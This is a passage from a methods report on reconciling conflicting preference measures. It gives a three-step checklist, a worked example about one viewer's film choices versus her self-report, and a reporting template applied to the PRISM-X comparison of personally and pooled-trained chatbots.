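1. **Is the disagreement bigger than the noise?** Put a confidence interval around each result, and don't treat "significant" and "not significant" as opposites. Then find out how often each target agrees with itself when people answer again, and work out how well two targets that noisy could agree if they reflected the same preference. If the actual agreement is about that high, there may be nothing to explain.
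2. **Are both results at the same level?** One may describe single choices while the other describes a person's general taste, a group's average or the order of competing methods. Recalculate them at the same level before comparing them.
3. **Do the targets answer different questions?** Write out what each one asked, including when and about what. If the questions differ, both answers can be right, and the evaluator should use the one that matches the claim.

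Suppose Ana chose comedies on 7 of 10 evenings but says she prefers documentaries. Her self-report is a single answer, so the evaluator should first ask her again on another day. If she still says documentaries, the evaluator can ask her each evening, before she chooses, which kind of film she would rather watch that night. If she now says comedy about 7 times in 10, the conflict came from comparing a general statement with particular evenings. If she says documentary and then puts on a comedy, her wishes and her behavior differ. In that case, a service that forecasts demand should use her choices, while one that helps her watch what she means to watch should use her wishes.

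Averaging the scores across targets is a poor solution. In the table at the start of this report, "always comedy" averages 45% across the four targets and "always documentary" averages 55%. "Always documentary" scores higher only because the average gives Ana's one answer to a survey question as much weight as ten evenings of viewing.

### A reporting template

A short table can let readers make these checks themselves. The one below covers the comparison of personal and pooled training in *PRISM-X*.

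| What to report | *PRISM-X* |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | People prefer a chatbot trained with their own past ratings to one trained only on everyone's |
| **Targets** | First choice, ranking, rating, willingness to pay, messages sent, characters typed, chatbot answered first |
| **Whose judgments, and when** | 530 people, blind, about two years after they gave the ratings used in training |
| **Baseline** | The pooled chatbot |
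| **Reliability** | No retest; ratings and rankings from the same sitting named the same favorite 69% of the time |
| **Result on each target** | Personal ahead on all seven, but only the rating lead (1.46 points) is significant after correction |
| **Level** | Averages across participants, not how many individuals benefit |
| **Sensitivity** | Rating lead falls to 0.4–0.7 points without the sets of conversations or participants affected by errors; adjusting for length removes the lead in rankings |
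| **Disagreement between targets** | Explicit and behavioral measures often name different favorites, which noise could explain |
| **Not tested** | Choices with real money, views on reflection, effects of longer use |
| **Supported conclusion** | Any average benefit over pooled training is small |
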